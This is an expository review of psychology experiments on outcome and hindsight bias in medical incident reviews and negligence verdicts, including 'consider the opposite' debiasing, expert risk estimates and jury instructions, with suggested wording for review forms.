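In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether outcomes affect the recommendations that follow an investigation. They recruited 212 people through the social media platform X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each person read about three invented incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation into each. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending. Nobody saw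 the same incident twice, so participants could not repeat an earlier rating, as many of Baron and Hershey's students had done.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 after low harm to 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after death. The difference of 0.26 between low harm and death is small, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.41 excludes zero. Ratings of the importance of investigating rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Lea and colleagues point out that the opportunity to learn was arguably the same in every version, because the outcomes differed only by chance. But a hospital owes a bereaved family an explanation, so the increase in the importance of investigating is not clearly an error.

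Participants rated the incident about equally avoidable after low harm (4.02) and after severe harm or death (3.98). Hindsight bias may still have affected both ratings, because all participants knew that something had gone wrong, even in the low-harm version. More severe harm may have added nothing to that bias.

Participants then chose up to five recommendations from a list of eight, which included two punitive ones. Of the 212 participants, 40 chose a punitive recommendation after low harm, 41 after severe harm and 62 after death. Most of the chosen recommendations were still not punitive, and a score for how far the choices focused on the system rather than on individuals did not change significantly.

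### Whether expertise already removes the bias

Punitive choices in the same experiment rose among experts as well as among everyone else.

| Group | Chose a punitive recommendation after low harm | After severe harm | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Patient safety experts (41) | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

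The share was 9.8 percentage points higher for death than for low harm among experts, and 9.0 points higher among the public. The experts' increase was only four people, from 6 to 10, and could be due to chance. But there is no sign in these figures that the experts reacted less to the outcome than the public did.

Lea and colleagues nevertheless conclude that expertise may reduce outcome bias. Their experts held staff less responsible than the public did, with average ratings of 2.82 for experts with a clinical background, 2.66 for other experts and 3.67 for the public. But these averages combine all three endings, so they show that the experts were more lenient, not that a death changed their ratings less.

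In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) compared how much outcomes changed the ratings given by junior and senior participants among 181 doctors and medical students. In one question, a friend turns down a guaranteed $10 to toss a coin for $15 or nothing. Participants rated such bets after wins and after losses, and the researchers added up the differences. A total of zero meant no outcome bias, and the maximum was 12. Students averaged 1.8, while attending physicians, the most senior group, averaged 0.6.

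Seniority may therefore reduce outcome bias without removing it. The evidence for medical decisions is weaker, because the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance. Liaw and colleagues also compared decisions about different patients and operations, so the outcome was not the only thing that varied. They report that a surprising number of students gave their age as 56 or over, which casts doubt on the personal data. In the Dutch experiment with emergency cases, Plaum and colleagues found no effect of years of experience.

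Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that the bias was concentrated in particular physicians whom a hospital could exclude as reviewers. Liaw and colleagues found that people who showed more bias on bets tended to show more on medical decisions, but the correlation was only r = 0.38. One score would account for about 14% of the variation in the other, too little to identify unbiased reviewers.

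### Judgements that the outcome hardly changed

In an experiment with 235 American psychiatrists, knowing the outcome affected their estimates of risk but did not significantly affect their verdicts on negligence. They reviewed two cases. In one, a psychiatrist in an emergency room sent home a man with suicidal thoughts. In the other, a psychiatrist released an inpatient who had arrived with thoughts of killing someone. Half the reviewers learned that the first patient had shot himself two days later and that the second had stabbed a man to death after five days. The researchers reminded all the reviewers to rely only on the hospital chart.

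Reviewers who knew these outcomes rated the risk at the time of release significantly higher, but they were not significantly more likely to say that the care fell below the accepted standard. A reviewer can think that a patient was more dangerous than the psychiatrist realised and still regard the release as acceptable practice. Small changes in judgement may also show on a seven-point risk scale but not in a yes-or-no answer about the standard of care, although Caplan's reviewers had only three categories and the effect there was large.

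The result is also less reassuring than it looks. Psychiatrists outside the main professional body for forensic psychiatry found negligence somewhat more often in both cases when they knew the outcome (p = 0.09 and p = 0.07). The researchers calculated that differences of that size would have reached significance only with almost three times as many of these participants. Members of the forensic body showed no significant hindsight bias in their risk ratings, but even without knowing the outcome they rated the risk higher than non-members did, so their estimates had less room to rise.

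Judgements were more stable in surveys of randomly selected doctors in Iowa. Each doctor read a malpractice case, with quotations from the expert witnesses on both sides, and said whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. The answers changed substantially when the patient's symptoms and history were altered, but only minimally when the outcome was. Leniency towards a colleague does not explain this, since 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care physicians in the three closed cases said they would have decided differently from the defendant.

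The wording of the question may explain it better. The Iowa doctors were deciding what to do for the patient, whereas Caplan's reviewers were grading a colleague. Hadjioannou's doctors also kept to their preferred plans after learning the outcome, even though their view of the case changed. Alternatively, the witnesses' opposing arguments may have made both decisions seem reasonable, as a consider-the-alternative instruction is meant to do. The surveys did not test either explanation. They were also small. About 220 primary care physicians answered across seven vignettes, or about 31 per vignette if evenly spread. With groups of that size, the margin of error for a difference between two proportions near 50% is about 25 percentage points, so a real effect of 10 or 20 points could have gone unnoticed.

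The directors' liability experiments also produced one contrary result. Knowing about the bankruptcy raised ratings of the chief executive's legal responsibility from 2.39 to 2.82 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, but made no significant difference in the second (3.28 and 3.32). In the second, participants who did not know the ending read a description of the bankruptcy and rated how responsible the chief executive would be if it happened. If that explains the missing effect, imagining a bad ending can influence a reviewer about as much as knowing it. This would be a problem for outcome-blinded review, since reviewers may guess that a case reached them because it ended badly. However, Strohmaier and colleagues had also dropped a question about negligence from their measure, which might explain the missing effect instead.

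### What vignettes cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments measured individuals' judgements, but panels or teams carry out many serious reviews. Colleagues might correct each other's bias, or a senior member swayed by the outcome might persuade the rest. The doctors in Hadjioannou's study discussed their case in groups, but nobody compared the groups' conclusions with those of people working alone. Lea and colleagues say a single lead often does most of the analysis even when a team is officially responsible, so the results for individuals may still apply to some team investigations.

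Reviewers in a vignette experiment all read the same few hundred words. An investigator with a full record must choose which notes to read closely and whom to interview, and knowing the outcome can influence those choices, so vignettes may understate the bias. But they may also overstate it, because a vignette leaves more for the reviewer to infer from the outcome than a full record does. The experiments cannot be used to determine which effect is larger.

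Participants in a survey also know that no colleague will lose a job because of their answers. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but pressure from a bereaved family or a worried employer might make them harsher. The Iowa surveys included one malpractice case that was still active, and the doctors who answered freely criticised the defendant. However, the researchers did not vary the outcome of that case, so it cannot be used to measure outcome bias when the consequences are real.

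Vignette experiments also don't test how outcomes affect which cases get reviewed, because reviewers are given a case that has already been chosen. Plaum and colleagues note that bad outcomes are more likely than good ones to prompt an investigation, even when the care was similar. Poor care that happened to end well may never reach a reviewer, and improving the reviewer's judgement cannot correct that.

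## Experiments on considering alternative outcomes

Fischhoff's students could not ignore a known outcome when asked to, and writing out their reasons did not lead van Sassen's supervisors to correct their scores. Asking reviewers to consider alternative outcomes gives them a more specific task. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) describes this as the most frequently recommended remedy for hindsight bias, but the paper's own experiments are the main reason to be careful with it.

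### How explaining another outcome should help

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever, a cough and a sore calf, diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics. The patient has a blood clot in the lungs and dies. A reviewer who knows this begins by asking why it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth, who ran the study of Nixon's visits, suggested that trying to understand an outcome makes the facts and reasons that fit it stand out more. In this case the sore calf stands out, because clots in the lungs often start in the legs, and the fever and cough now seem irrelevant. When the reviewer estimates how likely a clot had seemed at the time, the calf comes to mind first and makes the clot seem obvious.

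Explaining why pneumonia could have been right should work against this. The reviewer has to search the file for signs of pneumonia, finds the fever and the cough, and then has both sets of facts in mind when making the estimate. *Reasons for Confidence*, a 1980 paper on overconfident answers to general-knowledge questions, describes two ways people may favour one side. They may search their memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer they prefer, or they may find evidence on both sides but give too little weight to the evidence against that answer. Writing the evidence down should help with either problem.

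Listing what the doctor should have done is different from listing the evidence for the doctor's decision. "The doctor should have ordered a scan" describes a different decision, which the reviewer only thinks of because of the clot. It also offers an explanation of the death, and Roese (2004) argues that a thought about what might have been can make an event seem more inevitable when it explains the event satisfactorily. Such a list may also increase blame, because every item on it is something the doctor failed to do. By contrast, "the fever and the cough suggested pneumonia" describes the evidence behind the decision the doctor made.

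### Where "consider the opposite" comes from

*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 study in which Slovic and Fischhoff had participants read how several experiments had been designed. Some participants then learned the results, while others considered them only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Slovic and Fischhoff also asked people who knew a result to explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way. These people still showed hindsight bias, but less of it.

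The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because the comparison uses groups from two different experiments. According to Munnich and colleagues, the reduction appears when the foresight group from the first experiment is compared with the hindsight group from the second, since both had considered two opposite results. The groups that had considered only one result also came from different experiments. Differences in participants or procedure could therefore have made the reduction look larger or smaller than it was.

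The phrase "consider the opposite" comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Lord and colleagues proposed that several errors in social judgement share one source, a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first. One of their two experiments examined how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

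Lord and colleagues also presented evidence that participants were not simply giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. But neither experiment concerned hindsight, where considering the alternative is harder in one respect. Someone considering the opposite view on a social issue can come to think that it may be true, but a reviewer who already knows that the patient had a clot has to take seriously that pneumonia looked likely at the time.

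### Neuropsychologists and three diagnoses

Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) ran the test closest to peer review, in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*. They gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. A foresight group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Three hindsight groups first learned that one diagnosis was correct, then gave the probabilities they would have assigned if they had been making the original diagnosis. Other participants did the same tasks but also wrote one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those who knew the answer, fewer people showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

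This design has several strengths. The participants were professionals judging a case in their own field, and the alternatives were diagnoses that a competent colleague might have considered. One of the three reasons supported the correct diagnosis, so nobody had to argue against it. Arkes and colleagues also had people write reasons without knowing the answer, which a fair test requires.

The word "eliminating" in the title overstates the result. Hindsight bias became less frequent, but some people who had written reasons still showed it, and Sanna and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the technique weakens the bias but does not eliminate it. Counting biased people also does not measure how far their estimates moved. If everyone above a certain figure counts as biased, someone just above it can drop out of the count after a trivial change in their estimate. The neuropsychologists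 judged the probability of diagnoses, not the quality of anyone's work, so the experiment did not test whether writing reasons reduces outcome bias.

### Two alternatives and ten alternatives

If explaining one alternative helps, explaining many might help more. Sanna and colleagues tested this with the war between the British and the Gurkhas that Fischhoff had used. In their first experiment, 56 psychology students read the account. Some read no ending. The others read that one side had won, then listed either two or ten thoughts about "how this scenario might have turned out differently" and how the losing side could have won. They then estimated the probability that the losing side could have won.

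Among students who knew the ending, those who listed more thoughts about how it could have been different considered a different ending less likely. Those who listed two thoughts gave the losing side a 44.7% chance of winning, and those who listed ten gave it 24.1%. Students who did not know the ending gave an average chance of 55.2% to the side they were asked about.

The first experiment had no group that knew the outcome but listed no thoughts, so it could not show whether listing ten thoughts was worse than listing none. A second experiment, with 79 students, added that group. Students were also asked what probability they would have assigned to a win by the side that had reportedly won if they had not known the outcome.

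| Group in the second experiment | Judged probability of the reported ending | Gap from the group that knew no ending |
|---|---|---|
| Knew no ending | 48.3% | |
| Knew the ending, listed nothing | 58.2% | 9.9 points |
| Knew the ending, asked for two thoughts | 54.3% | 6.0 points |
| Knew the ending, asked for ten thoughts | 68.0% | 19.7 points |

Asking for ten thoughts doubled the bias, a significant difference from listing nothing and good evidence that the technique can backfire. The evidence that two thoughts help is much weaker. Sanna and colleagues report no significant hindsight bias after two thoughts and conclude that a short list can reduce the bias, but the two-thought group did not differ significantly from the group that listed nothing. By the formula for the share of bias removed, two thoughts removed about 39%, but chance could account for all of it. The 95% confidence interval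 for the remaining 6.0 points runs from about −2 to 14, which includes both no bias and the original 9.9 points.

The first experiment is no more encouraging on this point, since a gap of 10.5 points remained after two thoughts, almost the same as the average of 10.8 points that Fischhoff found without any debiasing technique. With 17 students in one group and 20 in the other, the confidence interval for the 10.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 23 points.

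The content of the thoughts may help explain why two had so little effect. One student wrote that the Gurkhas could have tried to assassinate British commanders, and another that an army with more fighters could have won. These thoughts change the actions or circumstances, so they resemble a list of what somebody should have done. Unlike a reason for each diagnosis, they do not bring back facts from the account that had pointed to another outcome. Asking how the losing side could have won encourages this sort of answer, and asking on a review form how an incident could have been avoided would do the same.

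### Why a long list can backfire

Students found it hard to produce ten thoughts. Those asked for ten listed 6.7 on average in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. The median difficulty rating was 6 for ten thoughts and 3 for two, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Sanna and colleagues believe that people inferred from this difficulty that few other endings had been possible, and so that the actual ending must have been close to inevitable.

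They based this prediction on earlier work in which people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six. In the second war experiment, the probability students gave the reported ending correlated more strongly with how difficult they had found the task (r = 0.78) than with how many thoughts they had listed (r = 0.51). That fits the explanation, but students may have found alternatives harder to imagine because they already considered the ending inevitable.

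Two further experiments separated difficulty from the number of thoughts. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), some participants contracted their brow muscles, as people do when making an effort, while they considered other outcomes. They rated the known outcome as more likely than participants who did not frown did. In the other experiment, a long list of alternatives had the same effect. Frowning added no arguments, so the feeling of effort alone seems to have been enough to raise the ratings.

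A 2003 follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, examined how people explain the difficulty of thinking of alternatives. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Those asked for 12 found the task hard, and their hindsight bias grew. But when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, the bias did not grow, and there was a trend toward less bias. Someone who knows little about football has no reason to think that alternatives are rare just because none come to mind.

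This could be a problem for peer review, which relies on reviewers who know the field. A cardiologist who struggles to think of alternatives in a cardiac case is unlikely to blame a lack of knowledge, so trying to list many alternatives may mislead a cardiologist more than a novice. The experiments did not compare experts with novices, so this is only a prediction.

Sanna and Schwarz (2004) found the same pattern with a real exam. Students listed 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, either before the exam or immediately after learning their grades. Thinking of three ways to succeed had the same effect on their judgements as thinking of twelve ways to fail. These experiments compared two, three or four thoughts with ten or twelve, so the number at which a list becomes too long is still unknown. It presumably varies with the case. Sanna and Schwarz worked on all of these studies, so replications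 by other researchers would strengthen the evidence for the backfire effect.

### Which alternatives help

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked whether the alternative must be the opposite of the outcome people have in mind. Explaining how a future event might happen makes people think it more likely, even when they know the event is hypothetical. In three experiments on prediction, participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judged what would happen.

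Hirt and Markman also wanted to know why a second explanation makes judgements more moderate. They illustrate the possible reasons with a pupil from special education who joins an ordinary class. Suppose one group explains why the pupil's work might improve, another explains why it might get worse, and both then explain why it might stay the same.

| What explaining two outcomes might lead people to do | Predictions of the two groups | Confidence |
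|---|---|---|
| Average the two outcomes they explained | The group that explained improvement is more optimistic | High |
| Become confused and choose the middle of the scale | Both groups choose the middle | Low |
| Imagine further outcomes for themselves | Both groups choose whichever outcome is easiest to imagine | High |

The distinction matters for review because a technique that only confused people would push every estimate towards the middle of the scale, including those that were already right. Hirt and Markman's results supported the last possibility. Participants' judgements became less biased even when the two outcomes they explained were not opposites, because they went on to consider alternatives that nobody had asked them about. In the clot case, a reviewer who explains why pneumonia was a reasonable diagnosis may therefore think of other possibilities too, such as heart failure.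 The reviewer does not have to imagine that the patient recovered.

In the third experiment, the effect depended on how plausible participants considered the alternative. Later work by Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), which Munnich and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Participants thought about which team might win a division of the American basketball league. Considering another winner reduced bias when that winner was easy to imagine, such as a different strong team, but only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Those people also became less biased about American football and the best television comedies, which suggests the exercise had put them in a more open frame of mind. Reviewers who dislike the exercise and fill in the form mechanically may gain little.

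A reviewer can also consider other causes of the outcome that did occur. Roese and Vohs conclude that this can reduce hindsight bias, and they regard focusing on a single cause as one of the bias's main consequences. In an incident review, someone might ask whether the patient died because of the diagnosis or because a laboratory result arrived late. But considering other causes does not directly help the reviewer see the evidence for pneumonia, so it does not replace considering another diagnosis.

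Showing people the evidence again can also reduce hindsight bias, without any explanation. In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012) asked students to judge whether blurred photographs contained a person. Other students estimated how many of the first group had said yes. When these students had already seen a clear version, their estimates were 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a person than for equally difficult ones without. The gap was 18 points when they had only read the answer and 8 points when they did not know it. In a later experiment, showing the estimators where the original viewers had looked reduced the bias. A reviewer of a missed tumour may likewise judge the original scan more fairly after seeing where the radiologist looked.

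### Why single successes and a pooled null can both be true

In their meta-analysis, Guilbault and colleagues also found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies with a manipulation meant to reduce it than in other studies. Manipulations meant to increase the bias made a significant difference. The first result seems to contradict Slovic and Fischhoff as well as Arkes, but it covers every kind of attempt to reduce the bias, many of which did not ask people to consider alternatives.

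Wu and colleagues counted the results for considering alternative outcomes alone. Across 18 questions in five studies, the technique significantly reduced hindsight bias on 10, significantly increased it on 2, and made no significant difference on 6. One of the two increases came from Slovic and Fischhoff's own study. If the technique had no effect, about one of the 18 results would be significant by chance, so ten reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. The count may still overstate the benefit, because answers to several questions by the same people are not independent tests and researchers may have left failed attempts unpublished.

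Wu and colleagues also cite studies in which warning people about the bias, or giving them repeated practice with feedback, did not reduce it. Averaging these techniques with more successful ones can hide the effect of the successful ones. Suppose that ten studies would each have found a bias of d = 0.39 without any technique. In four, participants name a plausible alternative, and the bias falls to 0.25. In five, participants are warned about the bias, and it stays at 0.39. In one, participants write a long list of alternatives, and it rises to 0.80. The average is (4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.39 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.375, which is almost no reduction, although naming a plausible alternative cut the bias by more than a third.

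Comparing different studies can also hide a reduction within one of them. Researchers testing a debiasing technique have a reason to choose material that produces a strong bias. If their material produces a d of 0.60 and the technique lowers it to 0.40, the technique has removed a third of the bias. But 0.40 is slightly above the average of 0.39 across all studies, so the technique would appear to have failed. It is better to compare people in the same experiment who did and did not use the technique.

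Some techniques have also failed that test. In *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a possible flood, and others whether it should have paid for them before a flood that had already happened. Three quarters of the first group said a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but went through a procedure designed to weaken the effect of knowing the outcome. Their answers did not differ significantly from the second group's. These participants had to reach a verdict on someone's conduct, as many reviewers do, whereas Arkes's neuropsychologists only estimated probabilities.

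The meta-analysis is therefore good reason to doubt that hindsight bias is easy to reduce, but weak evidence against asking for plausible alternatives in particular. The results for that technique support a partial reduction on some questions, but do not reliably show how large the reduction is.

### Attempts since 2020

In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated both Fischhoff's own work and Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment on scientific results. They confirmed the hindsight bias but did not repeat the part in which people explained an opposite result. Kneer and Skoczeń have since tried asking people to consider alternative outcomes in cases of possible negligence.

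Munnich and colleagues came close to testing the instruction itself, first with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, on subjects such as television and language delay in small children. One group did not know the results, one learned them, and one learned them with an explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite result could have occurred, and rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to recur.

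Across the two experiments, knowing the result significantly changed surprise in only one of eight comparisons, and the expected chance of recurrence in one of eight. Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the opposite result may have removed the bias. But every group did this task, so we can't tell whether there would have been any bias without it. The researchers planned to add a group that didn't do the task next.

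The foresight group's task may also have made the bias look smaller than it was. Before rating anything, these participants had to explain why the actual result might occur, without knowing that it had. Hirt and Markman point out that explaining a hypothetical event makes people consider it more likely, so the task could have raised the foresight group's estimates towards those of the people who knew the result.

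### A wording for reviewers

The experiments support asking reviewers for a few realistic alternatives, each backed by evidence from the case. A review form could use this wording: "Assume the same decision was made. Name up to two other explanations or outcomes that were realistic at the time. For each, give one fact from the file that pointed to it." The reviewer should answer before rating the decision. In the clot case, a good answer would be "pneumonia, because of the fever and the cough".

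The limit of two comes from Sanna's experiments, where asking for ten doubled the bias. The word "realistic" reflects Hirt and Markman's finding about plausibility. Asking for a fact from the file follows Arkes, who had neuropsychologists give a reason for each diagnosis, including the correct one. A form could also ask for a reason supporting the correct diagnosis, so that reviewers do not feel they have to defend the decision-maker. "Assume the same decision" should keep reviewers from listing what the doctor ought to have done. This instruction is based on reasoning about the mechanism, and none of the experiments described here tested the whole wording.

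The form's wording is "up to two" because sometimes there is no realistic alternative. If a nurse gives a patient a hundred times the prescribed dose of a dangerous drug, serious harm is the likely result, and a reviewer who cannot think of another realistic outcome may be right. Requiring two alternatives in such a case would produce far-fetched ones, which Hirt and Markman's results suggest would do little to reduce bias. A reviewer who finds only one, or none, should be able to write that down and go on to the rating.

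## Experiments on foreseeability questions and instructions to disregard the outcome

A review form can also include a structured foreseeability question, such as "How likely was harm, given what the doctor knew?", or an instruction to disregard the outcome. Most experiments on such wordings concern negligence, because jurors have to decide, usually after the harm has happened, whether someone should have recognised a substantial risk.

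Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports the most useful set of experiments, all ten of them preregistered, with 2,043 participants in total. Kneer and Skoczeń tried three techniques on the same cases: stating a probability before learning the outcome, considering an alternative outcome, and receiving an expert's estimate of the risk.

### The flood case

In the main case, a strawberry farmer called Ms Russel houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She took precautions against flooding in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

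Participants, all online workers in the United States, estimated how likely a flood had objectively been. They also answered a structured foreseeability question: how far they agreed that Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. Then they rated her negligence (whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk), her blame, and the punishment she deserved.

Among 169 people who used no debiasing technique, those who read about the flood judged her more harshly on every measure. The gap between the two endings was no smaller when the foreseeability question asked about her reasons from her point of view (d = 0.78) than when people were asked about the objective probability of the flood (d = 0.66).

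Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through an intermediate variable. Their results fit a chain in which reading about the flood led people to think Ms Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, which led them to consider her more negligent and so to blame her more. Once the analysis accounted for the ratings of probability and negligence, the ending had no significant further effect on blame. However, only about a third of the ending's effect on punishment occurred through those two ratings. If this account is right, a technique that corrects the estimate of risk should remove most of the ending's effect on blame but much less of its effect on punishment.

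Mediation analysis relies on correlations between ratings by the same people, so it can't establish which judgement came first. Someone angry about the deaths might call Ms Russel's reasons weak to justify blaming her. Nobes et al. (2023) similarly concluded, using a case about a suspected intruder, that outcomes affected blame mainly because people considered the agent more negligent when the outcome was worse. But the better test is to change the estimate of risk and see whether blame changes too, as the experiment with the expert did.

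The table shows the gap between the two endings in the flood case, as Cohen's d. A smaller number means the ending had less influence.

| Judgement | No technique | Probability stated first | Both endings described | Expert's estimate supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | not significant | 0.10 |
| Good reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | not significant | 0.25 |
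| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | not significant | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

These gaps compare a disaster with a dry year, so they combine the effects of bad and good news. The formula for the share of bias removed can't be applied to them because it needs a foresight group.

### Stating a probability before learning the outcome

Another 175 people took part in a simple form of staged disclosure. They read the case without an ending and answered the two probability questions, then learned the ending and answered all the questions.

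Kneer and Skoczeń found that every gap was smaller among people who had stated a probability beforehand than among people who had not. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the reductions could have been due to chance.

They repeated all their experiments with a second case, in which a driver tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. In one version he meets nobody, and in the other he injures another driver. The gap in blame between the two versions was larger with the technique (0.68) than without it (0.52). When both cases were pooled, stating a probability first significantly reduced the gap in judgements of the person's reasons (p = 0.001) and in punishment (p = 0.015), but not in objective probability, negligence or blame.

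Kneer and Skoczeń say that this weak result contradicts Karlovac and Darley (1988) and agrees with Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). The agreement is loose, because Kamin and Rachlinski tested a judge's warning and a request to consider alternatives. None of their participants stated a probability before learning of the flood, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether doing so helps.

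Kneer and Skoczeń see little practical use for the technique, partly because it is hard to arrange in court. An organisation that controls its own case files can arrange it more easily. In the experiment, making an early estimate mostly failed to keep people's later judgements steady. But the organisation can use the first estimate instead of the second, because an estimate written down before the reviewer learned the outcome remains a foresight judgement even if the reviewer later changes their mind.

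### Describing two possible endings

The next experiment had 321 participants. Some read both endings of the flood case as possibilities and were then told which one had happened, while the others read only the actual ending. Nobody had to come up with an alternative, so the task avoided the difficulty that made long lists backfire for Sanna's students.

Among those who read both endings, the actual ending no longer had a significant effect on judgments of probability, reasons or negligence. The gap in blame was 0.48, compared with 0.94 for people in the same experiment who read only one ending. The gap in punishment was 0.44, compared with 1.22. The 0.94 gap in blame is well above the 0.70 in the table for the same case and question, which shows that the size of the effect varies from sample to sample.

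The reduction was significant for reasons, negligence and punishment, but not for objective probability (p = 0.26) or blame (p = 0.07). When the results from both cases are pooled, the reductions are significant on all five measures in the table. Kneer and Skoczeń's results show no significant reduction (p = 0.54) for recklessness, which is whether the person actually knew of a substantial risk, although they write that the reduction was significant for every measure they used.

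A review form could use this technique in one sentence: "When the doctor made this decision, the patient might have had pneumonia or a clot; it was a clot." But an implausible alternative diagnosis could make the decision look better than it was. Someone who knows the field but not the outcome would be a good person to choose the alternative.

### Supplying an expert's estimate

Another 169 people read that the flood case had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The ending then made almost no difference to the objective probability (d = 0.10). Smaller, nonsignificant gaps remained for reasons (0.25) and negligence (0.28). The gap in blame was about half its earlier size (0.38) but still significant.

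This experiment supports the proposed chain better than the mediation analysis does because it changed the estimate of risk directly. It also shows that the chain is incomplete, since some blame remained even when the ending hardly affected the estimate. Baron and Hershey's participants knew the risk of the bypass operation and still gave lower ratings when the patient died. Telling people the risk can therefore correct hindsight bias but leave some of the outcome bias.

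The non-significant result for negligence is weak evidence that the technique removed the effect of the outcome. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.28 runs from about −0.02 to 0.58, so the true gap could be nearly as large as the 0.61 found without any technique. Over half the participants also gave a probability above the 5% they had just read. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that displaying the 5% more prominently might have had a greater effect.

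Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's estimate worked best of the three techniques. In the pooled results, however, it did about as well as describing two endings, slightly better on probability and slightly worse on negligence, blame and punishment. They did not test these two techniques directly against each other, so it is unclear which works better.

In the experiment, participants read the same expert estimate of 5% whether or not the flood had happened. In a real review, an expert who knows about the flood may say 15%, which would give reviewers a figure biased by hindsight but backed by an expert's authority. Kneer and Skoczeń urge care in choosing experts because experts' estimates influence verdicts so strongly. It would be safer to take the figure from records that predate the incident, or to ask someone who does not know the outcome, though for many decisions nobody can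 give a meaningful figure.

### Comparing cases side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń also had 84 people read both endings as the stories of two different farmers and rate the two together. The gap in blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49, and the gap in punishment from 1.18 to 0.63. The remaining gap in blame came from a minority of participants, since more than 60% rated the two farmers identically on every measure except punishment, where 49% did.

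They infer that most people do not believe the outcome should affect judgements of probability or negligence, and therefore that the larger gaps between separate groups are errors by people's own standards. This reasonably answers the suggestion that participants consider outcomes relevant. However, people may also give matching ratings to appear consistent, like Baron and Hershey's students who remembered an earlier rating and repeated it.

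In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), Sezer, Zhang and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison made outcome bias worse, though they had expected it to help too. Their participants judged someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good result, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results. The same happened when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. In the last of the five experiments, drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the results helped people who were judging both.

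The two findings are compatible because the pairs were different. Ms Russel and Ms Miller made the same decision, so anyone comparing them could see that their results differed only by luck. In Sezer's pairs, the person with better intentions had the worse result. Results are probably easier to compare than intentions, so a comparison would draw attention to the results.

Journals have retracted other papers by one of Sezer's co-authors over irregularities in the data. The retractions are a reason to want an independent replication of these five experiments before relying on them, though they do not show that anything is wrong with the experiments.

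Two real incidents nearly always differ in more than luck, so reviewers who compare them are closer to Sezer's participants than to Kneer and Skoczeń's. To reproduce the favourable result, reviewers would need to compare the case with an invented version that is identical except for a harmless outcome.

### Instructions from a judge

Kamin and Rachlinski used a flood case to test two kinds of instruction at once. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. If debris caught under the bridge in winter, the river could flood, and an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. American courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability. The operator was therefore worth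 hiring if the annual probability of a flood exceeded 10%.

| Group | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after a flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Jurors, after a flood, with debiasing instructions | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

The judge gave both groups of jurors a foreseeability instruction, telling them to assess the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". Even so, the ordinary jurors were 34 percentage points more likely than the committee to favour the operator, so the instruction did not eliminate the effect of knowing the outcome.

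The third group received additional instructions. Before the evidence, the judge asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of "all the ways" in which the event might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that there had been no flood. Together, these requests changed the verdicts by less than 2 points.

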